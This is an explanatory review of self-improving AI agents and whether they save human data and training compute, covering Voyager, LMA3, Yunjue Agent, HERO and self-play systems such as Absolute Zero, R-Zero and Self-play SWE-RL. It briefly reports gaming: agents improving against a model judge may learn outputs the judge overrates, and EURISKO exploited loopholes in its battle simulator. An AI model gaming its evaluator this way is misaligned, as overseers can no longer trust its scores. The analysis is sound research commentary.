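# Agents that keep improving themselves with less human data and training compute, and how to tell whether they do

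## The claim that self-improving agents save data and compute

A self-improving agent is an AI system that makes lasting changes to itself and performs better because of them. In current research, "agent" nearly always means a language model together with software that lets it act over many steps, such as running a program, reading the error message, trying again, and saving what worked. Most agents don't change themselves. A self-improving agent writes some of its own practice tasks, collects its own experience, or edits its own instructions and code, then uses the result in later tasks.

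In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, a survey from Fudan University, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that an agent able to evolve on its own could sharply reduce the human intervention and resources it needs, including the effort of collecting data and the computation used in training. Their short passage on this contains no estimate of either saving. They pointed to exploratory work in which agents start from nothing in a virtual world and learn to survive there, but conceded that criteria for judging this kind of continuous evolution are hard to set. They suggested testing continual learning, self-set goals and adaptation to new surroundings, and called these suggestions preliminary.

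That concession deserves more prominence than the survey gives it. Using less data or compute only counts as a saving if the agent performs as well as it would have with more. An agent that uses half as much but performs worse offers no saving that a smaller model wouldn't also provide. An agent can also save data without saving compute, or the reverse, and understanding why requires looking at its parts separately.

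### What an agent consists of

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at step *t* as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

The Greek letter θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that only training changes. Σ stands for the scaffold, which is everything around the model that its owner can change without retraining it. Ren and colleagues divide the scaffold into prompts, memory (with the rules for storing and retrieving things), tools, and control logic, which is ordinary code that determines what runs when and what the agent may not do. Other authors call the scaffold a "harness".

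The pair excludes the agent's running state, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished plan or notes, because that state normally disappears when the task ends. An agent that catches its own mistake halfway through a task has therefore not improved itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A corrected answer, even one that somebody keeps, does not make a better agent unless something reusable also changes.

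Self-improvement is a step from one version of the agent, A_t, to the next, A_{t+1}, in two phases. First, the agent runs on some tasks and produces a signal, such as a record of successes and failures, a critique or a proposed edit. Then an update rule turns the signal into a lasting change. In Ren and colleagues' definition, the rule can use all earlier versions of the agent as well as the latest, so it can undo a change that turned out badly.

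Suppose an agent that repairs software keeps failing because it submits its repairs without running the tests. It could write "run the tests first" into its memory, or store a skill, which is a reusable routine, that runs the tests and summarizes the failures. It could rewrite its control code so that it can't submit a repair until the tests pass. Or it could train its model on records of the attempts in which it did run the tests, until the model tends to run them unprompted. These methods all apply the same lesson, but they take different amounts of time and compute. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and compute-intensive, but stable and general in their effect. Changes to the scaffold, which here includes the memory, skills and control code, are quicker and easier to reverse, but more dependent on context.

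### What building an agent normally costs

People supply data at several stages. The underlying model first learns from an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans for other purposes. People then create tasks, worked answers, demonstrations, ratings, and tests of whether an attempt succeeded, all specifically for training. OpenAI's InstructGPT used what became the standard method. The model learns to imitate answers written by people, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second scores highly. A self-improving agent might do without much of the specially made data, but it still starts from a model trained on that initial text.

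Training compute is used to change a model's weights, and inference compute is used to run the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of three developers. Its closest category to training compute is research and development (R&D) compute. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with 42 percent going to R&D compute and 28 percent to inference, according to estimates from press reports. The Chinese company MiniMax spent 45 percent on R&D compute and 12 percent on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and its competitor Z.ai spent 59 percent and 3 percent in the first half of the year.

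None of the three cost breakdowns lists human data separately. If the two Chinese companies book data purchases outside compute and staff, those purchases must fall under the remaining "other" costs, which are 27 percent of the total at MiniMax and 15 percent at Z.ai. These shares give a rough upper limit on purchased data, but in-house staff who write or rate examples would be an additional cost. The compute half of the claim therefore probably involves more money than the data half, at least for companies that train their own large models.

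The compute half of the claim is also the more awkwardly worded, because Xi and colleagues wrote of the cost of *training*. An agent that changes only its scaffold trivially satisfies the claim, since it uses no training compute to improve. But it has to try out each change, usually on many tasks, and each attempt uses inference compute. Public accounts are little help in determining whether total compute falls. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first six months of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI's two compute lines give for all of 2025. The figure does not separate training from inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able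 to track.

### Deciding whether a change helped

An agent that edits itself without human feedback needs a program to tell good edits from bad ones. A verifier is a program that checks a result by a fixed rule, such as a test suite or a program that applies the rules of chess to decide who won. Where no such rule exists, as with an essay or a research plan, developers use a judge, which is a model that scores the result. A verifier takes little compute and is consistent, but it checks only what its developers specified. A judge can score almost anything but is sometimes wrong, and an agent that improves against it may learn to produce results that the judge scores too highly. Liu and colleagues list noisy and biased feedback among the main obstacles to reliable self-improvement, since an error accepted in one round becomes part of the agent that runs the next.

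A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. If an agent also uses the benchmark to improve itself, its score can overstate the improvement. Measuring the improvement therefore requires held-out tasks, which play no part in improving the agent or in choosing between its versions. People often overlook the second condition. Suppose fifty versions of an agent each have a 50 percent chance of solving any given task. If each version is scored once on a hundred tasks, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of five points, and the best of the fifty scores will on average be about 61 percent. A researcher who keeps that version and reports its score would be reporting an eleven-point improvement that does not exist. On a fresh set of tasks, the same version would average 50 percent.

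### Three test cases

Two stronger terms often appear alongside "self-improvement". *Open-ended* self-improvement keeps producing new and usable results with no preset final goal. *Recursive* self-improvement makes the agent better at improving. The recursive idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing ever better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the narrower definition, which requires growth in the capacity to improve, not just in task performance. Liu and colleagues call whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes the *improver*. An agent can get better for many rounds while its improver stays the same. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the agent keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.

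AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules by playing against itself. It contains no language model, but its chess run is a clear case of self-improvement, because its own play produced the data that changed its weights, the changes lasted, and it grew stronger. The run needed no human game data, but it did not save compute, because AlphaZero had to play every game it learned from. It was also not open-ended, because the goal of winning at chess was fixed from the start.

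Whether AlphaZero was recursive depends on what counts as the improver. Its network guided a search through possible moves and then learned to imitate what the search had found, so a better network produced better training examples for the next one. On a generous reading, that makes AlphaZero recursive. But DeepMind's engineers wrote the procedure of searching, imitating and repeating, and it did not change during training. The stricter reading, which treats this procedure as the improver, seems more useful, because otherwise nearly every system that learns from its own output would count as recursive.

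A model that engineers retrain every few months also improves, often by a wide margin. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) exclude this case because people curate the data and schedule the updates. They require that a change arise from the agent's own experience or feedback, that it last and alter behavior, and that the agent start some of the exploration itself. Conventional retraining meets only the second requirement. Gao and colleagues do not apply this definition strictly, because they regard full autonomy as an aspiration rather than the norm.

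The case has since become less clear. Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, published by the Associated Press in September 2026, reported that Claude was handling 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development. If a model does a quarter of the work on its successor, "retrained by engineers" is only partly accurate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened yet.

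The remaining case is an agent that keeps adding skills with no preset end. Voyager does this in the video game Minecraft, storing a small program each time it learns to do something new. Because the agent keeps these programs and has no fixed stopping point, this is open-ended self-improvement as long as the new skills are usable and not near-copies of old ones. It is not recursive by default, since the agent may write its five-hundredth skill by the same routine as its first. Ren and colleagues separate skills that act on the world, such as collecting wood, from skills that act on the agent itself, such as writing a new tool or reorganizing its memory. Self-improvement becomes recursive once the agent starts to improve the skills it uses to change itself. In the literature on robots and other embodied agents that *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews, most of the work achieves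 self-improvement, but few systems make a recursive update.

### Two ancestors

Long before language models, two researchers took opposite approaches to deciding whether a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) requires a mathematical proof. It describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine must therefore ignore any improvement it cannot prove, or cannot prove soon enough with limited time and memory. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, relied on his own judgment. EURISKO was a program that looked for new rules of thumb, and Lenat used it to design fleets for a space-war game by simulating battles and drawing rules from the winning designs. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981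 and, under changed rules, again in 1982. Every morning Lenat went through the night's output, threw out rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%. The simulated battles acted as a verifier, and EURISKO largely found gaps in it. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which made the first hit harmless. Lenat had also stored the program's control code in a form that EURISKO could edit, hoping that it would improve the way it worked, but he reported that those edits always led to bugs.

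## Letting an agent set its own goals, starting with no skills

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model do the sorting that Lenat did by hand every morning, and also decide what to try next. Their agent plays Minecraft, a video game with no set goal in which players gather raw materials and make better tools from them, first from wood, then stone, iron and diamond. Voyager improves only its scaffold and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 without changing them.

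### One goal through Voyager's loop

Voyager begins with an empty skill library, its store of programs that have worked. GPT-4 chooses every task, using a prompt that describes what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has already completed or failed. The prompt also includes the overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and an instruction to choose something new that isn't too hard for the agent at that stage.

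Suppose the next task is to craft a stone shovel, an example that Wang and colleagues show in part. GPT-3.5 first writes general advice about how to make one. Voyager then searches its library for programs that might help. Each program is stored with a short description and an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager computes a single embedding of the advice and any feedback from the game, then retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match it best. In a check of 309 searches, the right program was among the five 96.5 percent of the time.

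GPT-4 now writes a short JavaScript program, which Voyager runs in the game. The first version fails because the shovel needs two more sticks, and the sticks need two more planks. Voyager adds the game log messages about these shortages to the next prompt, and GPT-4 rewrites the program so that it counts the sticks, counts the planks, chops wood if there are too few, and only then makes the shovel. Voyager also adds error messages from the code to the prompt. In another example, one of these messages shows GPT-4 that Minecraft has no "acacia axe".

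After each attempt, Voyager gives the task and the agent's current state to GPT-4 in a separate prompt and asks whether the attempt succeeded. If the task was to make a shovel, for example, GPT-4 checks whether there is one in the inventory. If the attempt failed, GPT-4 writes a critique for the next one. After four failures, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on, but may retry it later. After a success, GPT-3.5 describes the program and Voyager stores it so that later programs can call it.

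Wang and colleagues used a model as the judge because, although a few lines of code could check an inventory for a shovel, they would have had to write a new check for every goal the agent came up with. The judge makes mistakes, such as failing to accept spider string as proof that the agent has killed a spider. It also receives only text, which limits the goals the agent can choose. The prompt forbids any task that has to be checked by looking at the screen, including all building, placing, planting and trading. Voyager built a house when people described what was wrong with the structure, and *VoyagerVision* (2025) later added image input to make building tasks possible.

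### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing agent designs, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflection on mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. The team told all three to explore and get as many items as possible. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 prompting rounds.

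Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs. AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25, Reflexion 5 each time, and ReAct never more than 4. Three runs is a tiny sample, but Voyager found more than twice as many items in its worst run as any competitor did in its best. But the count is a generous measure of discovery, because oak logs and acacia logs count as two items, and an iron helmet, chestplate, leggings and boots count as four.

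The speeds at which agents moved through the tool tiers need more careful interpretation. The table gives the average number of rounds before an agent made its first tool of each kind.

| Tool | Voyager | Voyager without skill library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | never | never |

The widely quoted figure that Voyager is up to 15.3 times faster comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 by Voyager's 6. AutoGPT's 92 has a spread of plus or minus 72, so the exact ratio means little. The middle column matters more for self-improvement because it shows that the skill library made little difference up to iron tools. The library's apparent advantage at diamond comes from a single run.

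Wang and colleagues then moved the agents to a new world, emptied their inventories and set them four tasks, such as making a compass or a diamond pickaxe, with a limit of 50 rounds. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, in about 19 rounds on average, and AutoGPT in none. Without its library, Voyager succeeded in eleven of the twelve, in about 30 rounds. The library therefore saved about a third of the rounds but explains almost none of the gap in success between Voyager and AutoGPT. GPT-4 had split the tasks into smaller goals for both agents, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from Voyager's judge, since AutoGPT counted a step as done if the code ran without an error. AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts when it could use Voyager's library, so the stored skills have some value to other agents.

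Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Voyager one at a time. Without the judge, the number of items discovered fell by 73 percent. With goals drawn at random from a list of 101 items, it fell by 93 percent, because a beginner can't yet make something like a diamond sword. Without the skill library, discovery leveled off late in the run.

Voyager scored higher when it chose its own goals than when it followed a list written by a person. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) cites this as a benefit of letting agents direct their own learning. But the comparison is a poor test of that benefit, because the list's ten steps led to mining one diamond, while the score measured how many different items Voyager collected. A fair comparison would have used a list written to maximize variety. The same paper notes that Voyager never adapts its loop of exploring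 and learning, so its self-improvement is not recursive.

### What "from scratch" left in place

Wang and colleagues wrote the aim of discovering diverse things into Voyager's prompt, though they describe the agent as exploring and learning "without human intervention". The agent also did not have to learn to survive, because when it died it came back to life nearby with its inventory intact.

Voyager started from scratch only in the sense that its skill library was empty. GPT-4 had already learned from a vast amount of human text, some of it about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues made access to a Minecraft wiki optional because even GPT-3.5 already understood the game well. They also wrote functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting, fighting and using chests, on top of an existing library that handles movement. Their prompts contain long lists of rules and worked examples. They limited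 what the agent could see at first, adding its full inventory to the prompt after seven completed tasks and its health after fifteen.

Much of Voyager's performance depended on the model it started with. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing code and nothing else changed, Voyager found only about a sixth as many items. Voyager showed that a good loop can turn a model's existing knowledge of a game into working programs with no new demonstrations. That is a useful result, but a smaller one than learning to play from nothing.

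### Agents that invent their goals

The term *autotelic agent*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", predates Voyager. It describes an agent that learns to represent, generate, pursue and master its own goals. To represent a goal, the agent needs a description, such as "slice a potato", and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as Voyager, used ChatGPT to supply both.

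The LMA3 agent acts by text commands in a simulated kitchen, with 25 steps per episode. It uses ChatGPT in three roles. As a relabeler, ChatGPT reads the record of an episode and describes up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not it was pursuing them. As a judge, it checks those descriptions. As a goal generator, it proposes a harder goal and splits it into two to four smaller ones that the agent has already mastered. Relabeling lets LMA3 learn from failed attempts, so it can fail to cook a meal and still learn how to open the fridge. Voyager has no relabeler and stores nothing when an attempt fails.

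The kitchen is the same in every episode, so LMA3 learns in a very simple way: it keeps a dictionary of the shortest action sequence it has found for each goal. Colas and colleagues chose this method to make fewer calls to ChatGPT, and they don't claim that the skills would work in another kitchen.

To see whether LMA3 learned anything people would care about, they wrote 69 test goals that the agent never saw. When a program with correct rules searched the stored action sequences, it found one for 98 percent of these goals. A conventional agent trained on those exact 69 goals reached 100 percent. LMA3 also produced about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, but different descriptions can mean the same action, as with "grab" and "pick up". Colas and colleagues therefore also measured variety with a formula that ecologists use for species:

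D^q = (Σ_s p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_s is the share of goals whose description begins with the verb s. With q = 0, the formula counts the distinct verbs. As q approaches 1, it also reflects how evenly they occur, so ten equally common verbs give 10, but if one of the ten accounts for nearly all the goals, the value is close to 1.

The goal generator added surprisingly little. Variety rose only slightly once it was in use, and a version without it (and without the improved examples described below) still covered 98 percent of the test goals. Most of the goals came from the relabeler, which described what had already happened. Colas and colleagues attribute the generator's small effect to the small kitchen, where it proposed one recipe after another. The choice of examples in the relabeler's prompt had a larger effect. Replacing eleven simple examples with eleven that were more abstract produced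 a lasting rise in variety, though those examples are a very small amount of human data. The judge was wrong about 9 percent of the time in each direction, and when it mistakes a failure for a success, the failed attempt is stored in the dictionary as a skill.

### Exploring a website before anyone asks a question

Some later agents still choose what to practice. When idle, *GenericAgent* (2026) uses a tree of its current skills to decide what to explore, although the exploration starts from a fixed prompt that a timer sends every six minutes. Other researchers train a model on tasks it writes itself, which the next section covers. In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) have an agent explore an unfamiliar website without a task and write a guide to it, which the agent reads later when it has questions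 to answer.

The agent receives no reward while it explores, but its training depended on one. For a guide K to a website E with a set of test questions T_E, the reward was

R(K) = Success(T_E | K) − Success(T_E | ∅)

or the share of questions the agent answers correctly with the guide, minus the share it answers correctly without it. Zhang and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers, covering 20 websites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote three guides to each site, and the smaller model learned to imitate the exploration behind the best one. The smaller model then wrote guides of its own and trained on its best attempts, for two rounds.

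On the WebWalker benchmark, the original Qwen3-30B model answered 22.0 percent of questions correctly without a guide and 19.5 percent with one it had written before training. With guides from Gemini, it scored 29.9 percent. After training, the model scored 40.9 percent with its own guides. Exploring without training therefore did not help, and the model had to learn what was worth writing down. However, the trained model also answers the questions, and Zhang and colleagues do not report its score without a guide, so some of the gain could come from training on long browsing sessions. The guides account for part of the gain, since they also helped four other models that had not had this training.

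The method still relies on human input for the 600 questions and answers, the instructions for Gemini, and a program that ranks each site's pages by their links and sorts them into groups before the agent starts. The guides also take a lot of work to make. Gemini's explorations averaged 375 steps, and a guide saves about four steps per question, so it would have to serve roughly ninety questions before it saved steps overall, though it would improve the answers from the start.

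### Starting with no tools

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the skill library to research questions. Yunjue Agent starts with no tools. When a question arrives, one model call determines which tools the agent needs, and OpenAI's coding system Codex writes any missing ones as Python programs. The agent works on 16 questions at a time, then merges tools that do the same thing and keeps the resulting set. It never sees the correct answers. It relies mainly on whether a tool runs or produces an error, which is a weak verifier because a program can run without errors and still return the wrong number.

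Yunjue Agent made only 97 tools while working through the 2,500 expert-level questions in the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark. It scored 48.0 percent, against 45.8 percent for the Gemini 3 Pro model it runs on, which had web search and a Python interpreter. The gain was larger on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, at 73.5 against 56.6 percent. The comparison scores come from other organizations' reports, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. In a closer comparison that Li and colleagues ran themselves with GPT-5 on 200 questions, the agent scored between 47.5 and 51.5 percent depending on its settings, and a version that wrote fresh code for each question scored 40.0 percent.

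They then gave the 97 tools to a new run on each of four other benchmarks. On two of them, the agent needed no new tools. Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.7 points higher than when starting with no tools. As with Voyager in its new world, the stored skills reduced the work much more than they raised the success rate.

To track progress, Li and colleagues divide the number of tools made so far by the number of times the agent has used a tool, and they compare the fall in this ratio to the fall in a model's error during training. The comparison is weak because the ratio approaches zero whenever the agent keeps using tools and stops making new ones, whether or not its answers are right. A toolset that stops growing is also an odd goal for an agent meant to be open-ended.

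Yunjue Agent also starts with some help. Li and colleagues give it a tool for reading images and several pages of prompts. Its most-used tools include ones for searching the web, fetching the text of a page and evaluating mathematical expressions. Li and colleagues describe these as emerging spontaneously, but their prompts require search and page-reading tools for any online task, and include a tool for evaluating mathematical expressions as an example to follow. The agent makes its own tools, but people supply all the questions, so it doesn't set its own goals.

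### A robot without demonstrations

Robots normally learn a task from people who guide them through it many times. *Practice Makes Policies* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HERO, a system that learns new tasks on a robot arm without such demonstrations. For an unfamiliar step, a model that interprets images marks points on the camera picture, such as where to grip, and software converts them into a movement. If HERO has already succeeded at a step with the same wording, it adapts the recorded movement to the object's new position. Once it has enough recordings, it trains a model that controls the arm and responds to the camera as the arm moves.

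People chose the four tasks, such as stacking blocks or finding a croissant in a drawer. HERO sets itself only the reverse tasks. For example, after putting packages in a basket, it takes them out so that it can practice again. This let it collect 664 successful recordings with an average of about one second of human help per step, and it once completed 46 steps in a row with no help. HERO also decides which attempts succeeded, and it was right 94.5 percent of the time.

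In 120 test attempts, the full system succeeded 86 percent of the time. Working out every movement afresh gave 76 percent, and using only the trained control model gave 70 percent. The difference between the last two results is about one standard error, so practice did not clearly make the robot better than the reasoning it had practiced from. The control model's one clear advantage was that it could cope when someone moved an object partway through. Reusing recordings took less than half as long per step as working out the movement afresh, but on its own it succeeded in only 67 percent of attempts.

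"Zero human demonstrations" means no demonstrations of these four tasks. The control model started from π0.5, an existing robot model, and Li and colleagues note that models of this kind rely heavily on human demonstrations. They also programmed the four basic movements (grasp, place, push and pull) that make up everything HERO does before the control model takes over. They list this as a limitation because designing the movements still takes human expertise and makes it harder for the robot to discover new kinds of skill.

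## Training a model on tasks it writes itself

In some systems, a language model writes practice tasks, attempts them and trains on the results. Voyager and LMA3 also set their own goals, but neither changes a language model's weights. Training on self-written tasks is the most direct attempt to save human data because, if it works, developers no longer need people to write problems and answers for that stage of training. It does use training compute, which Voyager's method does not.

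### One round of the loop

A language model acts as both a proposer, which writes a task, and a solver, which attempts it several times. The attempts vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. A check then decides which attempts succeeded. The solver earns a reward for each success, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the next round begins with the updated model.

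The solver needs several attempts because it learns from the differences between them. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the two successful answers much more likely and each of the six failures a little less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task. The proposer therefore has to write tasks that the solver gets right some but not all of the time.

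### How the proposer earns its reward

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the proposer according to *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, otherwise r = 1 − s

The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. If the solver attempts a task eight times, the reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.75 for two, and 0.5 for four.

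Chance makes very hard tasks less rewarding for the proposer than these figures suggest. If the solver has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, and the proposer will get no reward. For a task with a true success rate of *p*, the expected reward over eight attempts is 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)^8. This is highest when *p* is about 0.26, or roughly two successes in eight attempts.

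*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts this reward for an agent that repairs software. The proposer receives 1 − 1.8s for a task that the solver sometimes completes, −0.8 for one it always or never completes, and −1 for an invalid task. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.55. For valid tasks, this formula is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the two rewards rank valid tasks in the same order.

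R-Zero, a system from Tencent and several universities, has no correct answers to compare the solver's answers with. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, treat the solver's most common answer as correct and define p̂ as the share of answers that match it. The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. Before that penalty, the reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree. It therefore measures agreement, which is different from success, as the same 2 correct answers in 8 can show.

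| The six wrong answers | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward | Answer R-Zero trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 0.75 | 0.5 | Correct |
| Four the same, two different | 0.75 | 1 | Wrong |
| All the same | 0.75 | 0.5 | Wrong |

In the middle row, the R-Zero proposer earns the maximum reward for a question that will teach the solver a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues justify aiming for 50 percent with a lower bound on how much a solver has left to learn. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the solver answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p). The distance between the current solver and the best one that training could produce is then at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a setting of the training method. This bound is greatest at p = ½. But R-Zero can only measure agreement among the solver's answers, not the probability that they are correct.

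### Getting a verdict without human answers

Absolute Zero checks answers by running code. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to produce the output. The solver then gets one of three types of task. In the first, it predicts the output from the program and input. In the second, it gets the program and output and has to find an input that produces that output. Any input that works counts as correct. In the third, it writes the program from a short description and some example inputs and outputs. The system tests that program on examples the solver was not given, which makes it harder to succeed by memorizing.

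Before using a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. From then on, the proposer's prompt includes a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

Running a program shows what it does, but this only helps with questions about programs. Wei and colleagues consider a person who has only a Python interpreter to learn from. That person could master every detail of Python without learning most of what real software projects contain.

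R-Zero's majority vote needs no interpreter and suits mathematics, where answers are short enough to compare. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if three to seven of the ten answers agree. This removes easy questions, along with many that are so confusing that the solver's answers rarely match. But it still keeps questions on which the solver makes the same mistake half the time.

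Tools can bring information from outside the model into the loop. In *Agent0*, two agents built from the same base model compete with each other and can use tools over several steps. The paper presents this as an improvement on earlier systems that relied on the model's existing abilities and single exchanges. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives the proposer and solver a search engine. The proposer writes questions that require the solver to connect varying numbers of facts, and gets a larger reward for harder ones as the solver improves. A search engine can supply facts the model never learned, but unlike a Python interpreter, it doesn't determine whether an answer is right.

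Wei and colleagues' system, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), trains an agent on software bugs that it plants itself. The agent receives a real software project with everything needed to run it, but no instructions for running its tests. As the proposer, it works out how to run them, then breaks the project by deleting code or undoing past changes. It also removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it receives the broken project and a record of the removed or weakened tests, which shows what the repaired code has to do. The system then restores the original test files and runs them on the repair.

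This approach guarantees that every bug has a solution, because the original code passed the tests. SSR also restores each changed file separately and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This prevents the proposer from making a bug look bigger with irrelevant changes. SSR hides the project's history from the solver, which could otherwise look up the original code. When a repair fails, the solver's faulty code can become a new bug for another attempt, and such bugs look more like programmers' mistakes.

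SSR still relies partly on human work to judge solutions, because the tests must come from the original project. But the agent no longer needs a person to describe each bug, choose the relevant tests and explain how to run them.

### What the models gained

The systems used different benchmarks, so the table shows what each gained over its own starting model and can't rank them against each other.

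| System | Starting model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Code and math average | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | Code and math average | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | Code and math average | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Math average | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | Math average | 48.6 | 53.7 |

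Zhao and colleagues trained their Absolute Zero models with batches of 64 tasks for each combination of role and task type. Their best 7B model (one with about seven billion weights) started from the Coder version of Qwen and scored 50.4. Two other models that started from the Coder version and trained on 22,000 curated coding examples scored 42.4 and 44.3. The strongest competitor, ORZ, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples and scored 48.6, but it started from a different version of Qwen. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it started from the same version as ORZ. On Llama, it scored 1.3 points lower than a model trained on human data. Training on self-written tasks was therefore competitive with training on human ones, but not consistently better.

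The gain in mathematics is more surprising, because Absolute Zero trained its models only on programming tasks. The Coder model's math average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Some of this gain may reflect ability that the base model already had but didn't show, since the standard instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B already scored 37.0. Larger models gained more overall, with the 3B, 7B and 14B Coder models improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

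In each round, R-Zero trains the proposer for 5 steps and the solver for 15. Its abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points on "general-domain reasoning benchmarks" for the 4B model. That number matches the results on the project page, where the average also includes mathematics and the starting score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark is 37.4. The main table in the later conference paper gives that starting score as 50.6. In that table, the general average without mathematics rises from 26.3 to 31.2, a gain of 4.8 points.

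SSR started from a 32B version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Each run took 150 training steps on 512 high-end GPUs, with 448 generating attempts and 64 updating the weights. The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the agent never practiced on problems described that way.

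Those gains are relative to SSR's starting model. Wei and colleagues also trained a second model on the same software projects with the same settings, but gave it issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. SSR scored higher throughout training. They show this lead in a graph without stating its size, and they give the standard error of such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified as about 2 points. The result is good evidence that self-written bugs can replace human issue descriptions at this scale, but weaker evidence that they are better.

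There is little evidence so far that a model needs to *learn* how to choose its own tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the 7B model scored 45.4 and still achieved four-fifths of the full gain. Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from including the solver's success rate in the proposer's reward. LMA3's goal generator also added little. Training the proposer mattered more in R-Zero, where the 8B model achieved about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics with an untrained proposer, and the 4B model achieved only one-third.

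### How the loop breaks down

Most of R-Zero's gain comes in the first round, and scores later fall. In Huang and colleagues' four-round run, the 4B model's math average rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after the first round, 48.4 after the second and 49.1 after the third, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. The first round produced 84 percent of the peak gain. A 0.6B model peaked after one round and a 1.7B model after two, though the second round added only 0.01 points. All three models still finished above their starting scores.

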